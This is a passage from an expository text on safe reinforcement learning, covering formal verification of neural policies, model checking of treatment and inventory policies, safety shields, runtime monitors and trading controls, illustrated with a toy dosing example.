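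In the toy network, a normal reading gives h = x and k = 0. The network then chooses the large dose only if 0.45 + 0.3x ≥ 0.65 + 0.3x, which is impossible. This proves that it doesn't choose the large dose for any of the infinitely many readings between 0 and 1. A low reading gives h = 0 and k = −x, and the condition becomes 0.45 − 0.16x ≥ 0.65 + 0.05x, or x ≤ −0.952. If X includes readings down to −1, the solver returns one that meets this condition as a counterexample, and the doctors can look at the patient it describes.

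### The aircraft networks

The founding case for this kind of proof was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It either reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers modelled encounters between aircraft as an MDP and calculated a score for each advisory in each state by dynamic programming. They didn't use Q-learning, but the resulting table has the same form as a Q-table, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score.

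*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a version of the table with seven state variables, 120 million grid points and 600 million scores. Even after the developers had shrunk it by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft hardware required a table smaller than about 120 megabytes. A neural network that approximated the scores needed only 2.4 megabytes.

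This compression could change the advisories, because in many states the two best scores are nearly equal. A network trained in the usual way, to minimise squared error, kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% by penalising errors more heavily when they could alter the ranking. In millions of simulated encounters, the network outperformed the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. But these averages left open whether some combination of speeds and angles would make the network report no conflict with an aircraft directly ahead.

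Katz and colleagues tried to answer such questions for 45 prototype networks, each with eight layers and 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU has two cases, so a solver that tried every combination would have to check 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Earlier tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of this work by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows them to take values that violate the ReLU function. It then fixes these violations one at a time. It only occasionally has to split the problem by assuming that a unit is active or inactive, and it backtracks if the assumption leads to a contradiction. The search ends with a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

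With this method, Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small disturbances don't change the advisory. Proof suits this problem unusually well because the inputs are few and describe simple geometry, and engineers can agree on rules that no acceptable system would break. A doctor would find it harder to write equally firm rules about a patient with dozens of interacting measurements.

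### The price of an exact answer

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is valid. But no known method is guaranteed to find a counterexample, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Solvers often do much better in practice than in these worst cases, but nobody can promise in advance that a particular proof will finish.

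Bound propagation reduces the computation by overestimating the range of outputs the network can produce. It starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit can take. For normal readings in the toy network, h lies between 0 and 1 and k is 0, so Q(small) lies between 0.65 and 0.95, and Q(large) between 0.45 and 0.75. These ranges overlap, so the method can't exclude a large dose. The overlap is misleading because both outputs rise with h, so Q(large) can't reach 0.75 while Q(small) stays at 0.65. The method doesn't account for this because it calculates the two ranges separately.

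Splitting the input range solves the problem. For readings from 0 to 0.5, Q(small) is at least 0.65 and Q(large) is at most 0.60. For readings from 0.5 to 1, Q(small) is at least 0.80 and Q(large) is at most 0.75. The small dose therefore has the higher Q-value throughout both halves, which completes the proof.

The property holds if the over-estimated set of outputs misses the forbidden set, because the true outputs all lie inside the over-estimate. If the over-estimate lies inside the forbidden set, every input in X violates the property. If the two sets partly overlap, the method has to split the inputs again or stop without an answer. In the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially, so the hardness result still applies to bound propagation. It does work well on easy cases, though. When Marzari and colleagues compared tools on learned policies, bound-propagation methods consistently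 outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

A designer who wants to repair a policy needs more than one counterexample. *Enumeration* looks for the whole region of inputs on which the policy chooses a forbidden action, so that the designer can collect more data there, retrain the agent or build a shield, which blocks such actions at run time. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, a class of counting problems thought to be harder still than NP-complete ones. Marzari and colleagues give these results for VCAS, a benchmark based on vertical collision avoidance:

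| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Approximation error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |

The last two methods are probabilistic and rely partly on sampling. RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times as fast as the exact method and found nine-tenths of the unsafe region. That is very useful to an engineer who wants to know where the policy goes wrong, but it can't assure a regulator that no unsafe input remains, because the missing tenth could include the inputs that matter most. Even the approximate methods slowed down on harder tasks. In an aircraft manoeuvring task called Dubin's rejoin, RF-ProVe took 66 seconds to cover 90% of the unsafe region, and PREMAP took 656 seconds to cover 79%.

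### Proofs over most of the input range

A proof is easier when it covers a smaller set X of inputs. Much of the earlier work on network-control agents fixed one state and checked small variations around it. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, object that such checks cover little of the input space and require an expert to guess which states are worth checking. Their own properties cover most or all of every input's range.

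A property to be proved before deployment can't name the right action, since that differs from state to state and the designer usually doesn't know it. Zangooei and colleagues instead compare the actions a policy chooses in two related states. A robustness property requires that a small change in the inputs never causes a large change in the action. A monotonicity property requires the action to move in a sensible direction when an input changes. For example, a video player shouldn't choose a much lower picture quality because the connection has become faster. To verify such a property, they give a state to one copy of the network and the altered state to another, and use a solver to check whether any forbidden pair of actions is possible. With six quality levels and a ban on drops of three levels or more, there are six forbidden pairs to check.

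One of the three agents checked with this method, CMARS, allocates radio capacity to groups of mobile users. In a model with 30 possible allocations, a solver found a quiet state in which a disturbance of 0.001, on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, changed the allocation from 3 units to 29. An ordinary test would be very unlikely to try that exact pair of states.

The results for Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data, depended heavily on the size of the input region X. When Zangooei and colleagues restricted each input to 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. Over the full range, one solver found a violation of every property, while the other two failed to finish within the limit of 600 seconds per query. Because Aurora has nine inputs, the successful proofs covered only 0.7^9, or about 4%, of the input space by volume. Real traffic may fall mostly within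 that 4%, but that would need separate evidence.

Zangooei and colleagues also compared two networks for Pensieve, the video agent, one with 103,174 parameters and one with 27,142. The two earned nearly the same reward, but the solvers left about 45% fewer queries unresolved for the smaller one. A designer who expects to need a proof therefore has good reason to train the smallest network that performs well. A proof also applies to only one set of weights. Some queries proved safe at one stage of Pensieve's training became unsafe later, so an agent that keeps learning after deployment needs a new proof after each update.

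Most of these tools assume a network built from linear pieces with no memory of earlier inputs. Marzari and colleagues describe policies with memory as an open problem, because the solver would also have to be restricted to memory states that a real history can produce. If the restriction is too loose, the solver may report counterexamples that no actual patient could cause. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are also difficult for these tools because their attention mechanism isn't piecewise linear.

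Even a perfect step-wise proof would not reveal the main fault in the dosing agent unless someone already knew to look for it. The toy network satisfies a sensible monotonicity property because it never gives a smaller dose to a patient with lower blood pressure. But it also gives the large dose to patients in L, which causes more of them to die. Detecting this fault from the deaths requires following patients beyond the first dose.

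### From one decision to the chance of death

Closed-loop verification analyses the policy and its environment together. Once a designer fixes the policy, each state has only one action, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines the next state. Model checking can then calculate the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

Let d(L) and d(N) be the probabilities that a patient now in L or N eventually dies. If the agent gives small doses throughout, the dosing table yields

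d(L) = 0.1 + 0.3 × d(L) + 0.6 × d(N)

d(N) = 0.1 × d(L).

In the first equation, 0.1 is the chance of dying at once, and the other terms cover patients who stay in L or move to N. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.64 × d(L) = 0.1, so d(L) is 0.156. If the agent gives the large dose in L and the small one in N, the first equation changes to

d(L) = 0.2 + 0.8 × d(N),

which gives 0.92 × d(L) = 0.2, and d(L) rises to 0.217.

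Suppose the hospital requires that a patient who starts in L die with probability at most 0.2. The first policy satisfies this property and the second violates it. The hospital only had to specify the outcome it wanted to avoid, whereas a step-wise check would have required it to know which dose was wrong. Model checking can also find the best and worst results over all policies. In the example, the chance of death from L ranges from 0.156 under small doses to 0.391 under large doses in both states.

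For larger models, researchers write properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. It can express requirements such as "the probability that the patient recovers without first relapsing into L is at least 0.7". A model checker turns each property into equations like those above and solves them.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies this method to learned treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark Markov decision process built from about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states, nearly all of which stand for groups of similar patients, and 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

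Gross's tool, COOL-MC, starts in the initial state and queries the trained network for an action. It adds every state that could follow, then repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then analyses the resulting chain. Under the trained policy, the chain had the same 717 states as the full model, but 35,045 transitions instead of 112,821.

Gross first calculated what any policy could achieve in the full model. "Severe organ dysfunction" here means a score in the worst quarter on a standard scale. Lactate is a blood measurement used as a sign of metabolic distress.

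| Event | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
|---|---|---|
| The patient survives | 0.633 | 0.875 |
| The patient survives without ever having severe organ dysfunction | 0.299 | 0.467 |
| The patient has severe organ dysfunction and high lactate together | 0.205 | 0.415 |

Treatment can change survival in this model by at most 24 percentage points, the gap between the bounds. Knowing these bounds also helps researchers avoid expecting too much. A learned policy with a survival rate of 0.87 has almost no room for improvement, and an estimated rate of 0.95 must be inflated by an error.

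The trained policy reached the maximum of 0.875, but this is less impressive because Gross had already calculated an optimal policy with the model checker and trained the network to imitate it. During further training, a shield replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. He used a policy-gradient method rather than Q-learning, though the check would work the same way for both. He still had a reason to train a network, because the calculated policy covers only the listed states, whereas a network that takes 47 patient measurements as input can at least produce an action for other states.

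The exact survival figure also did not show that, in 93.4% of states, the input with the most influence on the network's choice was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This does no harm within the benchmark, where past doses and present condition have a fixed relationship, but that relationship might not hold in another hospital.

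Building only the states that a policy can reach reduces the model's size far more when the full model is large. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a policy to order platelets, which expire within five days, for a blood bank. The full model has 1,684,220 states and more than 20 million transitions, while the chain for the trained policy has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions. Over 200 steps (100 days), the policy had a 2.9% chance of running out of stock and a 1.1% chance of filling the store, which leads to waste.

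The full model was still small enough to check, and the optimal policy had a stockout probability of about 3 × 10^−10 and no chance of a full store. On a larger problem, where only the policy's own chain fits in memory, Gross would have known the 2.9% figure but not how far it was from the best possible. He also found that in about half of the stockouts, the stock had never fallen below five units beforehand. An alarm set at that level would have come too late in those cases, which is unsurprising because average demand on a Wednesday is eight units.

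When the environment has continuous states, such as positions and speeds, nobody can list them all. Researchers can instead apply bound propagation to whole trajectories by calculating a region that contains every state the system could reach after each step. Each calculation makes the region somewhat too large. If this error widened the region by 10% a step, the region would be almost seven times too wide after 20 steps and would probably include an unsafe state even if the policy were safe. Marzari and colleagues identify this loss of precision over long periods and the growth in the number of states as the main obstacles to multi-step proofs.

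### What a proof takes for granted

Critics of formal verification object that a proof is only as good as its model and its property, and the examples above support this objection. As Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge, a network that chooses the same action in every state fully satisfies their robustness and monotonicity properties, yet it would be useless. They therefore recommend using these properties as safety checks on agents that already perform well, and do not treat them as evidence that an agent is effective.

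A property can also cover less than its name suggests. In the platelet model, the stock counts as empty only if nothing is left after the next morning's delivery. If patients need more platelets than the blood bank has, ordering one unit for the next morning is enough to keep that day from counting as a stockout. The reward penalises unmet demand, but the verified property doesn't measure it. Gross's 2.9% is therefore exact for the property as written, but it isn't the chance that a patient goes without platelets.

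Errors in the model can reverse the conclusion. Suppose again that the hospital has only ten records of the large dose in L, with one death instead of the expected two. The model checker then solves d(L) = 0.1 + 0.9 × d(N) and computes a death probability of 0.110, lower than the 0.156 for small doses. The calculation is correct, but a hospital that relied on it would choose the deadlier policy.

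Defenders of proof reply that testing depends on the same kind of assumptions. Someone who tests an agent on 1,000 old records assumes that future patients will resemble those in the records, and counts only the failures they thought to look for. Testers seldom write these assumptions down, but anyone attempting a proof must first state the model and the property precisely, which lets other people dispute them. In the platelet example, anyone who reads the definition of an empty stock can see what it leaves out.

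An explicit model also lets the hospital work out how wrong the model would have to be to change the answer. Let q be the chance that the large dose immediately kills a patient in L, and suppose that all survivors move to N. The overall chance of death is then q / (0.9 + 0.1q). This equals 0.156, the chance of death with small doses, when q is one in seven. The doctors therefore need only establish whether q is above or below one in seven. Ten records are too few for that, but a thousand are probably enough.

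This reply is convincing for the dosing example, which has four rows of probabilities. It is weaker for ICU-Sepsis. Writing assumptions down makes scrutiny possible, but somebody still has to do it, and no clinician will read through 112,821 transitions and object to the doubtful ones. Gross takes the probabilities from a benchmark based on records from 2001 to 2012, and any errors in the patient data behind such a model carry over into its exact results. He repeats its creators' warning that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

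The objection is therefore stronger in some fields than in others. The proofs about the aircraft networks needed no estimated probabilities, because a step-wise check involves only the network and the stated ranges of its inputs, and the rules came from engineers who knew what a collision course looks like. A closed-loop proof about a sepsis policy depends on thousands of probabilities estimated from how past doctors treated patients. In a market, the model would also have to predict how rivals respond.

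## The case for limiting the agent while it runs

Advocates of run-time limits argue that proof is laborious because engineers have to repeat it after every update to the network. A hospital may not need a proof if a few rules separate tolerable doses from intolerable ones. A shield can then check each dose the agent proposes and replace any that breaks a rule, so nobody has to verify or interpret the policy itself.

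In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning. They stress that the shield's guarantee holds however slowly the agent learns, because it depends only on what the agent observes and the actions it proposes. The same shield can therefore work with a Q-table, a deep Q-network or one of the networks with memory that most proof tools can't yet handle.

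### A water tank and a game against the worst case

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method using the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear.

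The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, "next" refers to the following moment, "eventually" to the present or some later moment, and "always" to the present and every later moment. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. The overflow rule is "always (level < 100)". The valve rule is "always (if the valve is open now and closed next, it stays closed for the two moments after that)".

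The designer also supplies a coarse model of the tank, which describes what can happen but not how likely it is. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which an opponent picks any inflow and outflow the model permits. It first marks the states that break a rule. It then repeatedly marks any state from which the opponent can force a marked one, whatever the valve does, until there are none left to add. The controller can always keep the rules if it starts in an unmarked state. The shield allows an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever the opponent does.

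For the tank, this game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, which at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. A check that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could be closed.

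A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or it can overrule the choice afterwards. Q-learning works with either method because its Q-values already rank the actions, so the shield can pick the highest-ranked action it allows.

### When every dose carries some risk

A shield of this kind can't help the dosing agent. Either dose can kill a patient in L, and a patient in N can relapse into L, so no choice of doses guarantees that a patient never dies. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the absolute rule with a relative one. For each action they compute the lowest risk that any later policy could achieve, and the shield allows the action if

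δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk of any action in that state.

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. A value of 0.8 allows up to 1.25 times the minimum risk.

From L, the lowest achievable risk of death after a small dose is 0.156. After a large dose it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0156 = 0.2125, where 0.0156 is the lowest risk from N. The second risk is 1.36 times the first, so the shield blocks the large dose. In N the risks are 0.0156 after a small dose and 0.2156 after a large one, a ratio of nearly 14, so the shield blocks the large dose there too. The agent with a discount factor of 0.8, which preferred the large dose in L, now has to give the small one. Deaths fall from 217 to 156 per 1,000 patients who start in L, while the agent's expected reward falls by 1.4%. The hospital gets this result without finding or repairing the fault in the reward.

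But the result depends on the chosen limit. At 1.4 times the minimum risk, the shield allows the large dose in L and saves nobody. A limit on each decision also doesn't cap the total risk. With a limit of 1.37, the shield allows the large dose in L because giving it, and then the safest possible treatment, carries 1.36 times the minimum risk. Some patients relapse and receive the large dose again, however, which raises the overall risk to 1.39 times the minimum. The excess is small here, but Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices can violate the safety property with high probability.

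Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that a shield can't always enforce a limit on the probability of harm without interfering with policies that already satisfy it. In a medical version of their example, each patient is equally likely to be sent to ward A or ward B. Each ward offers one harmless treatment and one fatal one, and a very lax rule permits a death risk of at most 0.5. A policy that gives the fatal treatment in only one ward satisfies the rule, but a policy that gives it in both does not. When a patient in ward A is about to get the fatal treatment, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in ward B. If the shield blocks the treatment, it may interfere with a policy that gives the fatal treatment only in ward A. If it allows the treatment, it has to block the fatal treatment in ward B, which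 interferes with a policy that gives it only there.

Their remedy is to make the shield less permissive. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then works through logged choices and adds each one only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the overall limit. The order matters because adding a useless risk early can leave no room under the limit for a useful one later.

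### What shields prevent and what they cost

In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielding reduced reward little or not at all. A simulated car controlled by a deep Q-network never crashed with its shield and learned faster than the unshielded version, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when to surface and left performance unchanged.

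Jansen and colleagues report larger gains in Pac-Man, where the agent loses 500 points if it is caught. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the average score from −360 to 535 and the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it raised the share of wins only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the agent from being surrounded.

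These gains partly reflect the choice of task. When a violation also sharply reduces reward, preventing it improves both safety and reward, and an agent that doesn't have to die to learn about danger has more time to learn the rest of the task. More recent work separates safety from reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to reach a goal past lava on a slippery floor. The unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so its reward alone would have made it look safer than it was.

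Heck and colleagues measured how much freedom a shield leaves an agent. They used agents trained without regard to safety and set the risk limit at 0.2. Each cell below gives the resulting risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The δ-shield here is a variant that limits the difference from the minimum risk rather than the ratio to it.

| Task | Risk without a shield | No-risk shield | δ-shield | Shield built from logs |
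|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 797 states | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.097; 91% |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 states | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone delivery, about 87,000 states | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |

In two of the tasks, the δ-shield blocked nothing and the agent broke the limit. In the third, the δ-shield met the limit and was the most permissive, but nobody could have relied on that in advance. The original ratio rule was no use in any of the tasks because the lowest achievable risk was zero, and multiplying it by 1.25 left it at zero. The shield built from logs met the limit in all three tasks. Allowing a larger share of choices doesn't necessarily lead to more reward, though, because blocking one action can matter more than blocking a hundred others.

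Enforcing safety through training alone can sharply reduce an agent's reward. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) compared several such methods on simulated robots. Those with a zero-violation constraint often learned poor policies, while one that kept its performance frequently broke the safety limits. Adding a shield to an agent that had already learned to avoid risk reduced violations more than either measure alone, and performance stayed stable when the physical properties of the environment changed. But nearly all of this evidence comes from games and simulators, and Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small problems with discrete states.

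### Alarms for unfamiliar patients and falling performance

A shield's calculation is unreliable for a patient unlike anyone in its model, so designers also add runtime monitors, which raise an alarm or hand over control under set conditions. One common type checks the inputs. It may measure the distance between a new patient and the nearest patients in the training data, or test whether several networks trained on the same records give different outputs.

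Even an accurate input monitor raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar patients are rare. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the monitor flags 95% of these patients and 1% of the others. Among 100,000 patients, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar patients.

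Another type of monitor tracks outcomes, so it doesn't need a definition of what counts as unfamiliar, but it takes time. Suppose the hospital expects 15.6% of patients who start in L to die, and the agent has begun giving them large doses, which raises the rate to 21.7%. An alarm set at 23 deaths in 100 patients would go off about 3% of the time if the rate were still 15.6%, but it would detect the increase only about 41% of the time. With 500 patients and an alarm set at 94 deaths, the false-alarm rate is about the same, and the monitor detects the increase about 95% of the time. After 500 patients, though, about 30 more have died than would have died under small doses.

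A monitor can also check the shield's own assumptions. If the water level rises by 3 litres in a second, the model of the tank is wrong. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, any event that the model rules out counts as a win for the controller, so the shield then allows every action. That is reasonable in a proof, which covers only what the model allows, but an engineer would want an alarm at that moment.

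*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles uncertain observations by having the shield use a set of possible states instead of a single best guess. If a blood-pressure reading could mean either L or N, the shield can look for a dose that is acceptable in both. The number of possible sets grows exponentially, from 3 for two states to over a million for twenty, so calculating the allowed actions only for the sets that occur can be more practical.

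The system needs a fallback after an alarm, such as referring the patient to a doctor, switching to a simple fixed rule, restricting the agent to small actions or stopping it altogether. Referral works only if a doctor is available and still takes the alarms seriously after ten false ones in a row.

### Limits and kill switches in trading

Securities firms already work under such rules, which apply to both fixed programs and learning agents. In the EU, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to check every order before sending it. The checks include price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range, and limits on order value, volume and the number of messages. A throttle disables the system after a strategy has been executed a set number of times, until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

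The regulation also requires real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Before the firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and still works under stressed market conditions. It must then deploy the algorithm cautiously, with preset limits such as the number of instruments and the value of orders.

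The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, regulates the orders sent to an exchange rather than the algorithm that generates them. A broker with access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, fall outside price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, so a customer's trading agent can't loosen them.

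Knight Capital's trading losses on 1 August 2012 illustrate why the limit has to be able to block orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a faulty software deployment produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure. Knight's software did not learn, but a learning agent behind the same controls could have done the same damage.

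Limits suit learning agents better than testing duties do. An agent that adjusts its weights after every trade may change completely over a month, even if no single update is substantial. A firm can freeze the policy and test each retrained version, but the agent then adapts more slowly. An order limit works the same way whatever the weights are. It catches an order a hundred times too large, but not an agent that loses money slowly in small orders, or several firms' agents that together keep prices high while each stays within its own limits.

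### The shield needs a model too

Critics object that shields rely on the same assumption that made closed-loop proofs doubtful. If the hospital builds its shield from the ten misleading records of the large dose in L, the calculated risk of death is 0.110 for that dose and 0.140 for the small one, which is 1.27 times as high. With a limit of 1.25, the shield blocks the small dose, so every patient in L gets the large dose, which is actually deadlier, even if the agent had learned the right policy.

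Alshiekh and colleagues concede that some approximate model is unavoidable, since nobody can block unsafe actions without knowing which ones they are. But they argue that this model can be much simpler than the full problem. The water-tank shield needs only the highest and lowest flow rates. In Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues cut the model from about 10^50 states to 10^12 by ignoring which dots the agent had eaten, because dots affect the score but not the danger. The dosing example can't be simplified this way, and anyone who knows its probabilities well enough to build the shield could calculate the best policy directly.

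A shield can also account for what its designer doesn't know. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. As the agent learns, their method can estimate a range for each probability. A robust shield uses the worst value in the range, and an optimistic shield uses the best. If one of ten large doses is followed by a death, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the death rate between 0 and 0.53 with 95% confidence. If the hospital allows a total risk of at most 0.2, a robust shield blocks the large dose and an optimistic one allows it.

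After 1,000 large doses and 200 deaths, the range would shrink to between 0.157 and 0.243. But a robust shield never lets the agent collect those records, because it blocks large doses. Brorholt and colleagues recognise that an overcautious shield can prevent the learning that would correct it. The optimistic shield avoids this problem by exposing patients to the risk, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a ward.

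Other methods learn the safety information itself. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned estimate of future cost instead of a model, and its bound on expected cost during training depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Marzari and colleagues say that learned safety certificates shift the burden of verification rather than remove it, and the same is true of these methods. The objection is therefore serious for any medical shield that relies on estimated death rates, but much weaker for a cap on order size or on a sepsis agent's total dose. Setting such a cap requires a judgement about what is excessive but no transition probabilities.

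### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

A shield that blocks an action has to put something in its place. In trading, the obvious substitute is to send no order, which usually costs little. But cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't sell what the firm already holds, so a kill switch can leave the firm with a large position in a falling market. In network defence, disconnecting a server may stop an intruder but also stops the service. Withholding treatment from a patient in L is also a decision, and the patient may die as a result.

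When no action meets the risk limit, probabilistic shields still allow the least dangerous one. Jansen and colleagues' shield never blocks the action with the lowest calculated risk. Brorholt and colleagues' shield then allows any action within a fixed margin of the safest. The agent can therefore always act, but the limit no longer holds in the most dangerous states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative called a recovery policy, a second learned policy that takes over when the agent is likely to enter an unsafe state. It is most useful where danger is easier to recognise than the best action, but it also needs checking.

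It is often better for the shield to act before the agent reaches a state with no safe action. The water-tank shield always has a safe action because it keeps the agent out of states that lack one, and the Pac-Man shield failed where it checked too few steps ahead. This approach works only if a safe region exists. A patient who arrives in L is already outside it, so the hospital can at best require the shield to choose the action with the lowest risk and call a doctor.

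### An agent that never trained with its limits

A shield can also make a competent agent perform badly. Suppose a trading agent has learned to buy 10,000 shares in small orders and sell them all in one large order before the market closes. The firm then adds a limit of 2,000 shares per order. The agent buys as usual, but the limit blocks its sale, and the agent keeps proposing the same order until the close. Each block followed the rule, but the firm now holds 10,000 shares overnight, which neither the agent's designer nor the person who set the limit intended.

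The remedy is to train the agent with the limit in place. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield and the environment together form a new MDP, so a learning method that converges in ordinary MDPs also converges in this one. For this to hold, the agent must be able to see any part of the shield's state that affects which actions are allowed, and the rule for replacing blocked actions must stay the same. The trading agent would then learn to sell in five smaller orders. If the firm later tightens the limit, the agent faces a different MDP and has to learn again.

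An agent trained with a shield comes to depend on it. Suppose the dosing agent proposes a large dose in N, the shield substitutes a small one, and the agent credits the good result to the large dose. Alshiekh and colleagues allow this kind of update because the shield will correct the same proposal next time. But the table then gives both doses nearly the same value in N, so if someone switches the shield off, the agent may give the large dose, which kills a fifth of patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that the agent learn from the action actually executed. That keeps the small dose's estimate accurate, but the agent learns nothing about the large dose, whose entry keeps its starting value.

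*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* suggests that designers may discard a shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy under it. That is risky for a Q-learning agent, because an untested action with a high starting value would become its first choice once the shield was gone. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield that overrules the agent must stay on after training, even if it penalised every unsafe action the agent proposed.

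## The case for judging the policy by its outcomes

A hospital that buys a dosing agent wants fewer of its patients to die. A proof describes the agent's choices within a model, and a shield blocks particular doses, but neither measures deaths among real patients. Advocates of outcome-based evaluation therefore judge a policy much as doctors judge a new drug, by whether patients do better on it. Regulators approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

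This approach can expose a faulty reward if the evaluators measure something other than that reward. For the dosing agent with a discount factor of 0.8, the large dose in L would score better on discounted reward, but a count of deaths would show that the small dose is safer. But the choice of outcome still matters. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that an agent rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets may cause long-term harm by overusing drugs that raise blood pressure. An evaluator who checked only blood-pressure readings would also miss that harm.

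### Searching for failures in a simulator

Developers can run the policy in a simulator before it treats anyone. If the dosing agent treated 10,000 simulated patients who start in L, the share who died would usually fall within 0.8 percentage points of the true 21.7%. That is precise enough to tell this policy from one with a death rate of 15.6%. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a formal version called statistical model checking, which estimates from simulated runs whether a stated property holds. It suits models with too many states for an exact calculation, but it depends on the simulator's probabilities, as a closed-loop proof does.

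Doctors can also easily interpret the results. Emerson and Guy report that, in simulated type 1 diabetes, offline reinforcement learning raised the time in the healthy glucose range from 61.6% under the best existing method to 65.3%, without more episodes of low glucose.

Random simulation seldom reaches the unusual cases in which a policy fails, so testers also search for failures deliberately. The toy network from the discussion of proofs gives the large dose when the blood-pressure reading is below about −0.95, on a scale from −1 to 1. A tester who picked readings at random would need about 42 attempts on average to find one of these failures. A directed search uses the gap between the two doses' Q-values to choose which readings to try. The small dose's Q-value is higher by 0.158 at a reading of −0.2 but by only 0.074 at −0.6, so the search concentrates on readings near −0.6 and soon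 reaches the failures. As the number of inputs grows into the dozens, random testing becomes impractical much sooner than directed search does.

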